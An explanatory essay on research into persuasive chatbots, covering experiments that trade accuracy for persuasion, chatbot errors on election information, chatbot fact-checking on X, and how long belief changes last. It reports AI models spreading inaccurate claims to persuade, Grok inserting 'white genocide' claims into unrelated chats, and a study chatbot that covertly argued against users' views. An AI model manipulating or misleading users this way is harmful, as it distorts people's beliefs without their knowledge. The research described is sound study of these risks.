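People rarely find out which of a chatbot's answers were wrong, and many follow its advice whether it is right or wrong. So whether its corrections leave people better informed depends largely on *p*, the share that are right. Persuasive chatbots are a particular worry because some methods that make an AI more convincing also seem to make it less accurate.

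### Persuading people with more facts

The largest study of how AI persuades is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments in which 19 language models argued for one side on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Most positions were policy opinions, so neither side was simply right, but the researchers could still check the facts the AI cited.

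The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. The basic instruction just told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to people's moral values, or concentrate on facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

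Hackenburg and colleagues also measured information density, the number of checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the AI versions they tested, information density explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

Post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, made a bigger difference to persuasiveness than instructions did. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for two versions of Llama, Meta's freely available model. An earlier version of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports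 that the smaller Llama rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o from August 2024. The paper's headline gain of 51% probably comes from this increase.

Giving the AI personal information about participants added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points.

### The fall in accuracy

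The researchers used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web to score the accuracy of 466,769 of the AI's claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its scores were close to those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. But two of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

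| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (Llama) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Telling the larger Llama to invent information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

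The instruction to use facts similarly reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. GPT-4o also made more claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 to more than 25. Multiplying these averages suggests that a conversation went, roughly, from at most 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones to about 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate. That is about twice as many accurate claims, but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

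One plausible reason is that a model asked for many facts runs out of those it can state reliably and adds others that are less likely to be right. Choosing replies for their persuasiveness also does not reward accuracy. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The versions they tested averaged 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

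Persuasive chatbots aren't always less accurate, though. Training Llama on past conversations made it more accurate without making it less persuasive. In the chemtrails study, GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories almost as effectively when it was told to be accurate as when it wasn't.

### Arguing for political candidates

The side an AI argues for can also affect its accuracy, as Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate on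 the right.

The models had explicit instructions to be truthful, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai that accompanied the paper. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". Telling a model to be accurate may therefore protect people better on some subjects than on others, and better when the AI argues for one side than for the other.

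The AI relied mainly on facts and evidence here too. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, describes a test in which researchers told the AI not to make factual claims, and it became substantially less persuasive. This result is consistent with *Just the Facts* and has the same limitation, because removing factual claims can't show whether they have to be true to persuade people.

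The peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* shows that a reviewer of an earlier draft suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation to test whether accuracy mattered. That draft covered only the United States, where preferences had shifted by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. Such small shifts are unsurprising for candidates as famous as Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

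### Whether false claims do the persuading

Two things could explain why the more persuasive AIs were less accurate. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, perhaps because an AI can invent whatever suits its argument. Or making more claims might make an AI more persuasive and also lead it to get more of them wrong.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* supports the second explanation. Telling Llama to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, although this barely increased its rate of false claims. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that neither this paper nor the one by Lin and colleagues concludes that inaccurate information persuades better.

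That doesn't make the false claims harmless. Suppose that the effect of a conversation depends on the number of claims in it:

effect = *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (false claims)

A true claim adds *b* points and a false claim adds *b* + *c*. If *c* is zero, a false claim moves people as much as a true one. False claims would have no effect only if *c* were −*b*.

A later study suggests that *c* is close to zero. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had experience of persuading others, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

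The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a second experiment, the researchers made some of the AIs write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared. By then, the debaters had also practised against the AI and studied its methods.

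Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and the same was true of people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

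These are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly decide which claims would be false. Slowing the AI down not only reduced the number of claims but also made people enjoy it less and feel less understood. It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include something that matters to the person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

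Few people could check everything such an AI tells them. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people needed 33 seconds for each correct judgement, even with the relevant paragraphs in front of them. At that rate, checking 37 claims would take about 20 minutes, while a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

### Accuracy when a chatbot is just answering questions

The AIs in these experiments had instructions to persuade, but most people use chatbots that have no such instructions. The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests of ordinary chatbots' accuracy.

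One of them covered seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. Gardner (2026) reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, written for Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the analysis. The researchers used questions that Google's autocomplete suggests, so the wording resembled what voters type. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers were inaccurate or out of date, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

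McQue (2026) reported on the problem for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the NPR story and says that Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

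The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, had run a similar test in June, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The researchers put 20 questions about each of ten states to six models in English and Spanish. Of the English answers to ordinary questions about voting, 71% were accurate and complete, and 12% were wrong or out of date. In Spanish, the figures were 55% and 18%. GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules were changing or in dispute, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be for the whole country.

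Five of the 20 questions for each state contained a false or misleading claim, for example about noncitizens voting or tampering with voter rolls. The models did much better on these. In English, no model endorsed the claims in more than 4% of its answers (two out of 50), though Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers to 22% of the questions.

This is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about wrong corrections, because none of these questions contained a true claim that sounds suspicious, such as a real case of election fraud.

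Chatbots did much worse in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The two tests used different models and questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. Part of the difference may be that fact-checkers have been answering claims about noncitizen voting for years, while a false story from this week may have no published rebuttal for a chatbot to find.

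### When users repeat a falsehood

The election tests recorded only a chatbot's first answer. Someone who believes a false claim may well argue back, and if the chatbot gives in, it ends up confirming a claim it had correctly rejected. De la Fuente and colleagues note this limitation and warn that longer conversations could shift a model's answers toward the user's view.

Even a small tendency to give way could matter. Imagine a chatbot that rejects a false claim 96% of the time at first, and has a 5% chance of giving in each time the user repeats it. After five repetitions, it would still be rejecting the claim in

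0.96 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 74%

of conversations. (The 5% is made up for illustration.) The people who keep repeating a claim are also likely to be the ones who believe it most firmly, so these failures would mostly affect the people the correction was meant to help.

In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI almost never gave up a true answer that the researchers had told it to defend. This is some indirect evidence that AI can stick to one, but an ordinary chatbot isn't told which answer to defend. It has to work out whether a user who objects is right, and a chatbot that never gave way would never admit its mistakes.

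### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers

On X, formerly Twitter, users can ask Grok or Perplexity about a post by tagging the chatbot in a reply. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the first six months that users could tag it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact checks between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots.

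Grok's verdicts agreed with those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. These figures suggest that the chatbots were somewhat less reliable than another fact-checker would have been. They don't mean that the chatbots were wrong in more than 40% of cases, because careful people can disagree about whether an exaggerated claim is misleading or false. The version of Grok available to software developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the one on X, so results for one version of a model may not apply to another.

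### Putting error rates into the formula

None of the election tests measured whether people believed the answers, so estimating the effect on beliefs means borrowing persuasion figures from other studies. Suppose, as before, that right and wrong corrections each move people 12 points, and that corrections are wrong as often as the answers about voting were. For the seven services together, with an error rate of 13.9%, the average gain is

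0.861 × 12 − 0.139 × 12 ≈ 8.7 points

For Claude, with about one answer in three wrong or out of date, it is

0.667 × 12 − 0.333 × 12 ≈ 4 points

Both results are positive, but the choice of chatbot would make a big difference. The 12-point figure may also be too low for questions about voting, since few people have strong opinions about a registration deadline and many would accept whatever date the chatbot gives.

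The assumption about how often corrections are wrong is less certain, because the rate also depends on how many of the claims people ask about are true. If 900 in every 1,000 are true, as in the earlier example, a chatbot that misjudges 13.9% of both true and false claims would be wrong in most of its corrections, and the average gain from them would be about −2.2 points. Its confirmations would be right 98% of the time, so it could still be useful overall, but people would have good reason to check a correction before giving up a belief.

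### Why errors cluster

An average error rate can also hide subjects on which a chatbot is wrong much of the time. Suppose 90% of questions are about well-documented subjects, on which the chatbot makes mistakes 2% of the time, and the other 10% are about new or obscure ones, on which it is wrong half the time. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

A company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot is right 93% of the time, even though the chatbot's corrections on the new or obscure subjects might do no good on average. People may be especially likely to ask a chatbot about things they can't easily find out elsewhere. If half of someone's questions were about the new or obscure subjects, 26% of the answers would be wrong.

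Some of these clusters arise because the world changes after a model is trained. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, DeepSeek, a Chinese model, relied on information from past elections in 20% of its English answers, even though it could search the web. Election rules also differ between states and often between counties, so a chatbot may find many pages about voting in general but few about the rule that applies to the user.

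Chatbots also make mistakes about breaking news, since early reports often conflict. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyses about 130,000 posts from the war's first days in June 2025 and describes Grok's verdicts as inaccurate and conflicting. Two people who asked about the same event could therefore receive opposite corrections.

The sources available on obscure subjects may themselves be wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every American county. ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local Wyoming politicians as candidates for federal office. Many of the errors came from websites that also seemed to have used AI to write their pages. A second chatbot that searched the same sites might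 well have confirmed the errors.

Clusters of errors also make it harder for people to learn when to trust a chatbot, because its accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Everyone in a county may get the same wrong answer about local voting rules, so neighbours who compare answers could become more confident in that answer.

Better sources can make chatbots more accurate. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna in which leading models had to judge how accurate claims were instead of just calling them true or false. The models did poorly even when they could search the web and reason at length, but improved when the researchers gave them reliable evidence selected in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots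 with trusted election information, yet the *Post* still found significant errors. Someone also has to collect the evidence and keep it up to date, which is hardest for news that is hours old or rules that affect only a few thousand people.

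## How long the change in belief lasts

If people soon return to their earlier beliefs, a chatbot's wrong corrections do less harm and its right ones do less good. Most of the experiments so far measured belief within minutes of the correction. To find out what happens later, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again after days or weeks.

### Corrections written by people

Fact checks written by people seem to lose more than half of their effect within two weeks. In a 2021 study cited in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood showed fact checks to people in three countries and recontacted them two weeks later. About 40% of the original effect remained, and they could still detect it for 11 of the 17 issues. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation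 in 10 countries*, Porter, Wood and Yamil Velez found that 39% remained.

Coppock and colleagues also cite experiments in the United States and Great Britain on corrections of other COVID-19 myths, such as the claim that antibiotics can cure the disease. The corrections worked at first, but their effect had disappeared by the next survey several weeks later. Showing people the same corrections twice made no clear difference. These results may not conflict with Porter and Wood's, because an effect that has shrunk to 40% of its original size after two weeks could be too small to detect after a month or two.

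In experiments during the two months before the 2020 American election, Coppock and colleagues tested fact checks of widely shared false claims on 17,629 people. Their article reported that 66% of the effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* replaces these figures with 49% and 34%, and the 34% estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Only six of the claims had a follow-up after more than two weeks. The effect of correcting one of them, the claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their families, had hardly faded. Corrections of the other five had no detectable effect by then, so the 34% average describes none of the six well.

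A correction's effect may fade because people forget it or because they meet the false claim again. Craig and Vijaykumar (2023), in *One Dose Is Not Enough*, showed 468 British adults infographics from the World Health Organization that rebutted ten myths about COVID-19, such as that garlic cures it. The participants then read ten WhatsApp-style messages, five that repeated a myth and five that rebutted one again. The repeated myths regained some credibility. The second rebuttals did not lower belief any further, but they preserved the benefit of the first. The experiment took place in one session, so it shows that new misinformation can quickly weaken a correction, but it does not measure the effect over weeks.

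### Conversations with AI

Some conversations with AI have had much longer-lasting effects. In their first 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues recontacted participants after ten days and again after two months. At two months, they estimated that belief had changed by only 0.03 points since the end of the conversation, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.2 to 2.3. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, and these could have been the people who had changed their minds back. But even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, compared with 16.8 at first. (These figures predate the correction of the study's data.)

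Changes in political opinion have faded more. In the first experiment of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a side experiment whose result falls between these. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented a favourable view of it to some participants and a balanced view to others. The favourable chatbot made opinions more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. About 14% fewer people answered the second time.

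| Experiment | What the AI changed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About all of it |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion of social media | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Opinions on British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |

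Sevi and Mekik also report that the fall of about 4 percentage points in people's confidence in their political views persisted when they surveyed them again 10 to 21 days later. They had 1,293 participants who took both surveys. If this is the same project as the experiment with 1,968 people, about a third dropped out, which leaves more room for error than in the conspiracy experiment.

An early test by OpenAI found almost no lasting effect. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of whether the model's voice could shift the party preferences of more than 3,800 Americans. A week later, the effect of conversations with the AI was 0.8%, and the effect of recorded AI messages was −0.72%, slightly opposite to the intended direction. Most people already know which party they prefer, so the initial effect may have been small too.

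It is hard to explain why the conspiracy result did not fade. Facts may last better than opinions, since someone who learns that a piece of evidence for their theory was wrong has lost a reason to believe it, while someone persuaded about housing policy will soon hear arguments for the other side. But that would not explain why the human-written fact checks, which also concerned facts, lost about half of their effect within a week. The conversation itself may have mattered more. Participants had explained their own reasons and spent about eight minutes reading replies to them, which is probably more memorable than a short article about a claim that was new to them. They had also chosen theories they believed, so they may have kept thinking about the answers afterwards.

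These explanations are all guesses, because the experiments differ in topic, length and participants at the same time. A researcher could test the last one by giving some believers a conversation and others a fact check on the same theory, and recontacting both groups later.

### Whether wrong corrections last as long

The long-term effect of a chatbot depends on how fast its wrong corrections fade compared with its right ones. Let *a* be the share of a right correction's effect that is left after some time, and *w* the share of a wrong one's. The average gain is then

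*paA* − (1 − *p*)*wW*

If 70% of a chatbot's corrections were right and each one moved belief 12 points toward the chatbot's claim, beliefs would at first move an average of 4.8 points closer to the truth.

| Share left: right corrections | Share left: wrong corrections | Average gain later |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.9 points |
| 100% | 40% | 7.0 points |
| 40% | 100% | −0.2 points |

If the effects of right and wrong corrections fade equally, the benefit shrinks but people are still better off on average. If only the effects of wrong corrections fade, the benefit grows with time. If only the effects of right ones fade, the chatbot ends up doing slight harm, even though it helped people at first.

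How long people believe a wrong correction may depend on how soon they come across the right answer. Someone told by ChatGPT that Maduro had not been captured would have learned the truth from almost any news programme. But a voter given the wrong registration deadline may hear nothing more about it until the real one has passed. False beliefs from wrong corrections could therefore last longest on obscure subjects, where chatbots also seem to be least reliable.

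Researchers can't easily measure how long the change in belief lasts, because they have a duty to undo any harm they cause. Coppock and colleagues showed some participants misinformation without a fact check, but gave them the fact check at the end of the first survey because they thought it unethical to leave people misinformed and could not be sure that everyone would return for the second. Their later surveys therefore measured the lasting effect of the misinformation together with its correction. The chemtrails experiments have the same limitation, since the researchers corrected the AI's false claims within minutes.

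*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) cites a review in which fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported telling participants which specific claims were false. Some participants in the other studies may therefore have left with false beliefs, but without a follow-up nobody knows how long they kept them.

Greene and Murphy studied the effects of a careful debriefing. In May 2020, readers of an Irish news site each saw two invented news stories about COVID-19 among four true ones. One invented story linked coffee to milder symptoms, and another claimed that the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants the invented stories again and explained that they were made up.

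A week later, 1,547 people took part in a follow-up, just over a third of those who had completed the original study. On average, they rated the truthfulness of the invented stories at 20.6 out of 100, down from 28.9. The share who falsely remembered the events from the news fell from 12% to about 7%. Greene and Murphy looked for a "sleeper effect", in which people forget a warning but remember the misinformation, so that the misinformation's influence grows with time. They found no sign of one in people's plans to drink more coffee, eat more spicy food, get vaccinated or download the app.

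Some effects of the invented stories remained after the debriefing, however. At the follow-up, 7.1% of people who had already seen an invented story about vaccine complications remembered it as real news, compared with 2.1% of those seeing it for the first time. Belief in the story about the app was the hardest to remove. Even at the end of the follow-up, just after the researchers had told everyone it was invented, more than a fifth of participants said they believed it.

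This study can't show what would have happened without a debriefing, because everyone received one. By the second survey, participants knew that the researchers had shown them fake stories, and they were more sceptical even of invented stories they had not seen before. Overall, they did not get better at telling true stories from fake ones by memory. Some of the fall in belief may have been general suspicion, like that of Carla, the hypothetical participant who trusts everything less after any talk of misinformation.

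Other evidence suggests that AI doesn't need to be right to have a lasting effect. The AI in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* argued for whichever position the researchers had assigned, and more than a third of its effect remained a month later. Velez and colleagues' chatbot gave a one-sided view of social media, and more than half of its effect remained after three weeks. Neither AI was wrongly correcting a fact, so the effect of a false claim that people can look up might fade faster. Still, neither study suggests that people automatically return to their earlier view after an AI gives them a slanted case.

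OpenAI's voice experiment suggests a way to test wrong corrections directly. The researchers debriefed people only after they had completed the follow-up a week later, and then played them messages supporting the other side. They recruited only in states where one party was almost sure to win the Senate race, presumably to avoid affecting an election. A similar delay might be acceptable for wrong corrections about harmless trivia, although researchers would need a way to reach people who did not come back.

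### Lasting beliefs and lasting skills

Someone can permanently give up a false belief after talking to a chatbot without getting better at recognising other falsehoods. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to judge news for themselves in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. They recruited 105 people for three sessions over four weeks and analysed data from the 67 who finished and passed the attention checks. Conner-Simons describes the same experiment for the MIT Media Lab in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, so his article is not separate evidence.

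In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o, which tried to change their minds if they were wrong and agreed with them if they were right. After judging the items again, they judged some new ones without help.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, with the AI's help instead of without | +21 points on average |
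| New items after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| First items of the session, before using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |

The AI helped people while they were using it. Participants who had been wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and those who had been right kept theirs in 99%. But the researchers had removed the six items that their system misjudged, so this shows only that people followed good advice. A less accurate AI could have lowered their scores just as easily.

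The fall on new items is more worrying, and it came almost entirely from fake items. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who get used to an AI checking the news for them become less watchful. Participants also agreed with the AI more often as the weeks went on. One described being "fairly passive in this process" while the chatbot checked the facts.

However, the experiment had no group that judged the news for four weeks without an AI, so scores may have fallen because participants became bored or the later items were harder. Tiredness at the end of a session could also explain why the fall was larger after using the AI than before it. The results are stronger evidence that people did not learn to detect fake news than that the AI made them worse at it. If they had been learning, their scores at the start of each session should have risen, but there was no sign of a rise.

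Many participants thought they had learned something. The researchers classified 18 of the 67 as sceptical of the AI at first but later feeling that it was teaching them. One said in the last session that the AI had taught them to compare several credible sources. People who overestimate what they have learned may be less likely to check a claim when no AI is available.

The way the AI talks may affect how much people learn. When it asked guiding questions, participants tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). People may learn more from working out an answer than from being given one. But Rani and colleagues tested many such strategies and did not assign them at random, so the result supports running another experiment more than it supports redesigning chatbots.

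### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People use chatbots for months, so small influences might add up even if the effect of a single conversation fades. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that did something similar more discreetly could change people's minds over time.

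Researchers built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks, so that they would come to know and trust it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about the economy. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

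| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home screen, but even by the end the share was only 60%. If the hidden arguments affected nobody else, their average effect on this 60% was

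0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A remark in passing is evidently much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. The weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect was building up.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. If that effect faded to about 40% of its initial size within a month, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, which is four times the effect of the hidden persuasion rather than ten times.

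Corrections are usually more like the open conversation. A person who asks Grok whether a post is true has already chosen the subject and wants an answer, so the chatbot doesn't have to bring it up. A company that wanted to mislead people could probably do more by slanting these answers than by slipping its views into conversations about something else.
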